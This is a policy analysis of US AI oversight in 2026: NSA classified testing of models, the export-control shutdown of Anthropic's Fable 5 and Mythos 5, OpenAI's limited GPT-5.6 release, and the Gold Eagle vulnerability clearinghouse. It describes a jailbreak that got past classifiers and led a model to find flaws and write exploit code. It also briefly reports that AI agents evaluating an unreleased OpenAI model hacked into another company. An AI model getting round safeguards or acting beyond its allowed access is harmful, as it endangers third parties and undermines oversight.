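The NSA's main qualification for testing models is its experience breaking into computer systems. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to attack-test the leading models. "Only" is too strong, because CAISI's 40 or more evaluations show that civilians can test models too. But the NSA does have more resources, and tens of thousands of people work at the Maryland compound that houses its headquarters.

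The NSA also knows things it cannot share with a civilian laboratory. It watches foreign hackers, so it can judge whether a model would give them an ability they lack. In principle, it could also check whether a model finds a flaw that the agency has kept secret, which would be a reason to report the flaw to the supplier.

Classifying the tests also makes it harder for developers to train models to score just below the threshold, and for foreign governments to learn which hacking abilities the United States considers dangerous. Rosen and O'Brien, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, welcome the classified benchmark as part of a more systematic approach to security risks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise argues that a government benchmark is a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided,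 although section 3(c) of the 2026 order rules out a mandatory regime for now.

Support for giving the NSA access crosses party lines. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said "it would be insane not to" make sure the agency had the most capable hacking tools, Defense One reported in May. His argument is a reason to equip the NSA, but not necessarily to let its director decide which commercial models are covered. The agency's expertise is not a sufficient reason either, because CAISI's agreements already let specialists from other agencies join tests in classified settings. The government could have used the NSA's knowledge while leaving the decision to a civilian official.

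### Objections to an intelligence agency as evaluator

Keeping the test questions secret is easier to defend than keeping the rules secret, because publishing how long a review can last, how partners qualify or how a developer can object would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking that a civilian regulator would normally conduct. Such rulemaking would let a bank or a small developer read a draft and send comments.

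The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about errors, because no qualified outsider can catch a mistake if the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. The research centres do not depend on AI developers for money, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check, than of the companies.

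The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Defense One reported in May that the agency was testing Mythos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, later that month, officials were finalising a classified contract that would let the agency keep using Anthropic's products despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The contract would bar use of the model on Americans' data.

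The NSA could gain from a long review, because its own hackers could use a powerful model while foreign targets had no access to it. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this. The order addresses part of this problem by calling for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but those limits are in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. Section 3 does not require testers to tell suppliers about flaws that a model finds during a review, though a separate clearinghouse under section 2 coordinates repairs.

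Accountability is also weak for other reasons. By June, CISA, which the NSA director must consult, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. It had also gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The Brennan Center also describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. Trump has since put Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced that choice.

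Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to give the testing job to civilians, as telling reporters that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". Congress oversees the NSA through its intelligence committees, which work largely in secret. Legislators can discover misuse through this oversight, but banks do not learn from it why they did or did not get early access to a model.

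A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

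The *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Ted Budd's office, defended the centre's work, calling CAISI a trusted resource for AI developers and praising its public comparisons of Chinese and American models. Those comparisons are useful to banks, which need to know how soon freely available models will be able to do what only restricted ones can do today. Most banks cannot use classified results to plan for that change.

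CAISI did not stop testing. Gizmodo expected it to continue evaluating models internally, and VandeHei describes AI companies reporting research findings to both CAISI and the NSA later in the year. The two arrangements now overlap:

| | CAISI's agreements | Section 3 of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | National security abilities and risks | Hacking ability |
| Central body | Civilian testing centre | NSA, with other agencies |
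| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Public results | Some reports until the June pause | Benchmark and threshold classified |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Both arrangements could miss models that a company uses internally and never plans to release. Rosen and O'Brien want the NSA to test these too, because developers usually use their most capable models internally first. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and its researchers traced the incident to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model. Testing models shortly before release would probably have been too late to catch it.

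## The US export controls of June 2026 and the dispute over licensing

President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to set up voluntary reviews of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market with a private letter. The department lifted the restrictions later that month, but people still disagree about whether the United States now has licensing in practice, meaning that developers need government permission before they release a model.

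### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for cyber defenders. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by then, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. It warned that it probably could not make any model immune to "jailbreaks", ways of getting round safeguards.

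Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers at Amazon got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised its concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*).

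The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times (2026), which cited a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models running.

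### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks described the jailbreak as allowing "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's first response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), described a technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws. The company acknowledged the exploit code only in its later account. It added that every model it had tried could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

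If so, an attacker would have gained nothing from the particular answers that Amazon's researchers obtained. But the comparison is weaker evidence about what other users might have obtained, because a test on easy flaws cannot show whether the same technique would have worked on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

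This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, but if accurate, it is awkward for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)). Neither he nor Sacks gave test results that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's.

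The jailbreak also does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) suggests another reason. American officials were worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

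Many people suspected a different motive because the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use AI models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in their government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). No American company had received this label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could still sell to banks under the label, which it challenged in court.

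Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was meant to punish Anthropic or to protect national security whatever the consequences, but called it "cartoonish" either way.

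Other facts make revenge a less likely motive. The complaint came from a company with a financial stake in Anthropic's success, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model of similar ability. The evidence fits a real security concern better than a plan to ruin Anthropic. However, mutual distrust may have made officials quicker to coerce the company after Amodei refused their request.

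### What changed before the order was withdrawn

Daily talks followed the shutdown. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed away to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies listed in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

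The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Lutnick wrote in the letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

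Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. No such scale existed in June, so the company and the government had no agreed way to judge whether Amazon's finding was serious.

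### How an "is informed" letter works

Export rules apply to information as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to permanent residents.

The Commerce Department usually publishes its export rules, but an "is informed" letter tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Published regulations authorise such letters, so the department does not need to issue a new rule each time. The company is bound as soon as it is informed. Congress has also exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules. Kessler said the letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

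The Commerce Department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreigner in the world.

An export letter cannot directly stop Americans from using a model in their own country. This one had that effect only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship or residence could have kept serving many of them, but the letter would still have cut off foreign customers and foreign engineers. Rozenshtein notes that those engineers might include the people needed to fix the problem.

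### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

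Neither power fits the letter easily. The first concerns a short list of countries, but the letter also barred British and Canadian users. The second comes with a process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be right for the first power, but it does not settle what the second requires.

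A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. When a customer in London sends a question to Anthropic's servers, the customer receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

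The department could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the mere possibility of copying should matter more for an AI model.

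Rozenshtein considers the government's legal position more plausible. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the entire models, including their answers about cooking or tax. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

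Another objection is that the controls violate the First Amendment, which protects the exchange of information. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, and Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that exemption, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials". Congress expressly protects such materials from economic sanctions, but in a different statute from the one Lutnick used, so this argument is less certain than the one about remote access.

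The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued. That left little for a judge to block, so the licensing questions may stay unresolved until the department sends another letter. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead publish a technical threshold in an existing category of the export rules. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence.

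### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, rivalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but did not build a complete working attack on a browser by itself.

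OpenAI complied on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations approved by the government received the model. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. It objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and should not become "the long-term default".

CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for public release. A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the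 government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | The Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices |
| Legal force | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | None |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody, then more than 100 American organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 organisations |
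| How long it lasted | 18 days | 13 days |
| How it ended | Lutnick lifted the controls, with conditions | OpenAI released the model after further tests |

### The argument that this amounts to licensing

The executive order rules out using its review process to create a licensing requirement, but critics on the left and right argue that the government has created one anyway. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that several together did.

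Its argument starts with the government's power to remove a model from the market. The June letter showed that officials could do this overnight, without a new law or a court order. This part of the argument accurately describes what happened, though a court might have found the letter unlawful.

The argument also assumes that officials will use the power, or threaten to, against a developer that turns down a "voluntary" request. Sacks says the letter to Anthropic came about this way. A remark Kessler made in July also supports the assumption. When a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied, according to S&P Global, that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the order's process.

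The argument continues that developers therefore seek the government's agreement before they release a model. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what happened to Anthropic. It probably did, but that does not prove that OpenAI complied out of fear. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the shutdown. Anthropic's promises are clearer evidence for the argument, because Lutnick made lifting the controls depend on them and they also cover future models.

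If this is right, officials in effect decide when the public gets a leading model and who gets it first, as a licensing authority would. The think tank worries that a president could use this power to favour a political party or a company in which his family had invested. But it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with court review and mandatory disclosure. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear law. Both therefore object mainly to the lack of rules for using the power.

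The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026). Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get permission. In this respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a normal licensing law, which would set out what they must prove and how to appeal.

### The government's case

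Officials say they acted reluctantly against a specific danger after Anthropic turned down a reasonable request. Sacks said they wanted Fable 5 back on the market as soon as possible, and it returned in less than three weeks. The White House maintains that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing is voluntary.

These points support a strong objection to the critics, which is that a rare emergency power is not a licensing system. Regulators can order a carmaker to recall a dangerous car without requiring a permit for each new car model. Under licensing, every AI developer would need official approval before releasing a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a licence, and only one letter of this kind to an AI developer is publicly known. Many other models, including open-weight ones, were released in 2026 with no sign of official permission.

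The objection applies well to the letter of 12 June, which resembled a recall. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had not yet released the model and officials had identified a high level of ability but no particular fault. Kessler's remark also turned an emergency power into a standing warning. The arrangement in June and July was therefore close to licensing for the few companies with the most capable models, while most other developers could still release models as they wished.

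The outcome when a leading developer defies the government's wishes would be a better test of whether developers are free to refuse than the word "voluntary". The only public example is Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, which ended in a shutdown. If a developer later refused and was not punished, that would count strongly against the critics.

### What the shutdown meant for banks

In April, Trump administration officials encouraged Wall Street banks to use Mythos to find their own vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Two months later, another part of the administration cut off access to Mythos's successor without warning.

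The immediate damage was probably limited. Mythos 5 had been available for only three days, so no bank can have come to depend on it. Some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview, and banks could still use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's other models. Large banks also had many known flaws waiting for repair, which they could keep fixing during the two weeks without the best tool for finding more.

The shutdown may also have affected banks that had never had access to the model. Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry, joined Glasswing in June to search its own systems (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic changed its terms in May to let members share their findings with community and regional banks outside the programme. Any pause in members' searches could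 therefore delay warnings to small banks and fixes to the software they rent.

The original letter also created a staffing problem for large international banks, because many of their security engineers are foreign nationals. Even if Anthropic had restored access for Americans, an American bank would have had to stop these engineers from using the models. The letter of 26 June solved this for the organisations on its list, but banks based abroad had to wait longer.

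More than 170 technology executives protested in an open letter that the order took the strongest tools away from cyber defenders while China's AI was advancing quickly (DW). The order did not stop attackers from using Chinese models, including one that Anthropic said could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. It kept attackers from trying stronger jailbreaks on Fable 5 while Anthropic improved the safeguards, but how much that helped depends on how serious Amazon's finding was.

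Banks now have to plan for losing access to an AI model as they would for losing any other service they depend on. A bank that uses one model to check its code can keep a second developer's model ready, but it could lose both, since the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models within the same two weeks. An older model, or an open-weight model run on the bank's own computers, would be a safer but less capable backup.

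## The Gold Eagle clearinghouse and the backlog of repairs, from July 2026

To deal with the software flaws that the most powerful AI models find, Section 2 of President Trump's executive order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, a central service where government and industry could pool reports of flaws and decide which to repair first. It opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

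### Why faster discovery creates a backlog

AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still do much of the repair work. A maintainer, the person or team responsible for a program, has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. If five companies scan the same program with similar models, the maintainer may get five differently worded reports and have to read them all to discover that they describe the same flaw.

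Microsoft's July update fixed 570 flaws (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*), up from 78 in March, when the 12-month average was 93 (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday March 2026*). Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 for July, plus 427 in Chromium, the open-source code behind Microsoft's Edge browser. Analysts differ on what to include, but both July totals are several times the usual number. Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes, so a bank does not have to install hundreds of separate patches. It still has to test the bundle, though, and a bigger one changes more code that the bank's own programs may rely on.

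### One flaw's route through Gold Eagle

Suppose a bank's engineers use an AI model to check an open-source file-transfer program and find a flaw that lets an outsider take over the server. A security company and a university find the same flaw that week, and all three report it to Gold Eagle.

Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and merges duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in an older system called VINCE, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Coordinated disclosure means giving the maintainer time to write a patch before the public learns the details. On VINCE, an online platform, the finder, the maintainer and outside coordinators can discuss the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE and has done this kind of work since 1988 (K&L Gates'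 *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026)).

The coordinators next decide how urgent the flaw is. They use the same method as CISA, which ranks flaws by a set of questions instead of a numerical score. CISA's *Unlocking Vulnrichment* describes three of these questions: whether attackers have an exploit or are already using one, how much control the flaw would give them, and whether they could automate the attack. The flaw in the example gives full control, so it would rank high even before the first known attack if attackers could also automate its use.

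Then somebody has to write the patch. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a White House official said that engineers from government and industry would help fix flaws, and that administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaking them. Finally, every bank that uses the affected software has to install the patch, and a bank that rents its system from a supplier has to wait for the supplier to install it.

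Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes reports arriving in VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle, but CISA describes the opposite order. CISA's version is probably right, because it uses VINCE for its own disclosure programme. CISA also tells people to keep sending traditional reports straight to VINCE, which may explain the discrepancy.

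### What Gold Eagle can and cannot do

The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, and CISA helps to run it. The White House order requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations.

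Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three kinds of participants: AI developers and others who search for flaws, software companies that write patches, and critical infrastructure operators who install them. The government did not name the members at the launch, but the White House official said that Anthropic's Mythos would help with the search.

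Gold Eagle is voluntary and cannot make a researcher report a flaw, a supplier write a patch or a bank install one. Mayer Brown notes that the government has not explained whether participants must commit to patching. Bank supervisors can order banks to make repairs, and CISA can order civilian federal agencies to do so. After the June order, CISA issued a directive that encourages those agencies to rank repairs by demonstrated risk.

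Even mandatory deadlines do not guarantee repairs. CISA lists more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used and sets dates by which federal agencies must fix them. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said agencies were missing those dates.

The NSA's involvement raises a different problem, because the agency spies on foreign computers and could use a central store of unrepaired flaws to do it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute behind VINCE, and K&L Gates points out that institutes of this kind must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. The June order does not forbid the NSA from using what people submit. The main limit is a 2015 law on sharing threat information, which restricts how the government uses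 information that qualifies for the law's protection.

Little is known about Gold Eagle's results. The White House (2026) said when it announced the service that it had already begun receiving and ranking flaws "from across industries and sectors", but gave no number of reports, participants or patches. On 14 August CISA explained how the screening worked. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that unless a baseline was set then, "nobody will ever know if this helped". The government appears not to have published a baseline by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Eagle has made repairs faster.

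### What the repair figures show

The best public figures on the backlog come from the security company VulnCheck, which reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 percent of these 5,083 flaws were marked as fixed.

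This is good evidence that reports from one very productive source were arriving much faster than confirmed repairs. Maintainers had not necessarily ignored the other 96 percent. Some reports may have been only days old, some may have described minor problems, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger recording it. A flaw also counts as fixed once a patch exists, even if no bank has installed it.

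By mid-November, VulnCheck had also counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities in all software for 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

At 1.4 percent, about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws were exploited. The same share of fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 would have been under 700, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled even though the share has barely moved. The true number is probably higher, because researchers can count only the attacks they discover, and attackers had had little time to exploit flaws recorded in November. The share also doesn't measure damage, since one exploited flaw in a shared payment program could do more harm than a hundred in software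 that no important organization uses.

The 1.4 percent figure does not show that attackers will use only about 68 of Anthropic's 4,866 outstanding flaws, because the two sets of flaws differ. The general total consists mostly of published flaws of every kind. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger are still secret, so an attacker would have to find them independently, and Anthropic chose which programs to search.

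### The case for central ranking

If attackers use only a small share of flaws, choosing the right ones to repair matters a great deal. Suppose a bank has 1,000 unrepaired flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and the bank can fix 100 this month. If it picks at random, it will fix one or two of the 14 on average. If a good ranking puts ten of the 14 in the first 100, the same staff will fix those ten and leave four. The ten is illustrative, since nobody has published a measure of how well Gold Eagle ranks flaws.

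The government may be able to rank flaws better than a bank can, because it knows which industries criminal gangs are attacking and what foreign spies want. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that warning people about a flaw and telling them what to do was "a really important role for the government". Chainguard runs its own coordination scheme, so Lorenc had little commercial reason to promote a public one.

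*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that acting CISA director Nick Andersen made a similar case in August, calling for "ruthless prioritization". This seems to contradict FS-ISAC's advice in April that banks should assume attackers are exploiting every flaw or soon will be. The steady 1.4 percent supports Andersen's view so far. But FS-ISAC's warning concerns a time when exploits become easy to produce, and a ranking based on attackers' past behaviour could miss that change. A bank can follow both by fixing the highest-ranked flaws first without permanently exempting the rest.

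### Experts' doubts

Many specialists think Gold Eagle addresses the wrong part of the problem. Krell said security teams already had more repairs than they could finish before AI added more, and that coordination does not provide the engineers or scheduled downtime needed to install patches. Justin Beals of the compliance company Strike Graph wants the scheme to track who must patch what, and by when. These are strong objections to any claim that Gold Eagle will clear the backlog. They are weaker objections to ranking repairs, because ranking matters most when a team cannot fix everything.

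The screening stage may add less than officials hope. Lorenc thought the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because companies had become much better at separating real flaws from a model's mistakes. Most researchers will also keep reporting directly to the maintainer, so Gold Eagle will see only a fraction of all flaws. Moussouris thought the clearinghouse could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

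Capacity is a more immediate concern. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts, and without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months. For a serious flaw, that delay could cancel out the benefit of a better ranking. A finder who also reported the flaw to the maintainer at the same time would avoid most of the delay.

People also disagree about whether the government should have built a new service and whether the Treasury should lead it. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, said that private companies were doing the job well and that the administration should restaff CISA, to which Congress had assigned the government's part. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have started their own coordination schemes. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which is a reason to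 involve the Treasury. But flaws in shared software also affect hospitals and power companies, and maintainers have worked with CERT and CISA for years. The Treasury has no such relationships with maintainers, and that may matter more than its knowledge of banks when it asks a volunteer to prioritize one repair over another.

### What a bank risks by reporting a flaw

A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A bank that reports a flaw in a widely used program may reveal that it runs that program, but every other user benefits from the repair. Reporting a flaw in the bank's own code is riskier, because the report shows how to break into that bank and doesn't help any others. A cautious bank would therefore have good reason to report flaws in widely used programs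 and withhold those in its own code.

A report also creates a record of when the bank knew about the flaw. If the bank leaves the flaw unrepaired and thieves later use it, customers or shareholders can point to that record. An examiner could also ask why the repair took so long. Staying out of Gold Eagle may be risky too. Consumer Finance Monitor says bank regulators may eventually treat taking part, or at least considering the clearinghouse's warnings, as a sign of sound risk management.

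Hackers could also steal a central store of unpatched flaws, which Moussouris called a "bug jackpot" for them. The government's recent record gives banks some reason to worry. Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA in June about reports that a contractor's employee had kept passwords and cloud keys for the agency's systems in a public online repository, reportedly named "Private-CISA". The OCC's email breach had already made two large banks more careful about what they sent to their regulator.

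The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which unhelpfully has the same initials as the agency CISA. It deals with some of these dangers better than others:

| Danger to the bank | What the 2015 law offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator uses the report against the bank | Limits on using shared information for enforcement | An examiner can find the same flaw independently |
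| Somebody sues | Protection against claims over the act of sharing | Claims that the bank knew of the flaw and failed to repair it |
| The report becomes public | Exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and no loss of legal privilege | Reports that do not meet the law's conditions |
| Competitors who cooperate face an antitrust claim | An exemption for sharing threat information | Cooperation on other matters |
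| Hackers steal the report | Security requirements for the government's handling of it | The harm, once attackers have the details |

Companies do not get these protections automatically. K&L Gates warns them not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government, or that it has gone through the channel the law requires. Wiley Rein suggests that contracts with Gold Eagle's participants could fill some gaps, but a contract between a bank and the government would not normally stop a customer from suing. A separate programme, for "protected critical infrastructure information", also protects approved submissions from public disclosure and regulatory use. The 2002 law behind it has no expiry date, so it may be safer for a bank worried about what Congress will do.

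### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with gaps between some of them. The law had 11 weeks left when Gold Eagle opened. A stopgap funding bill then moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

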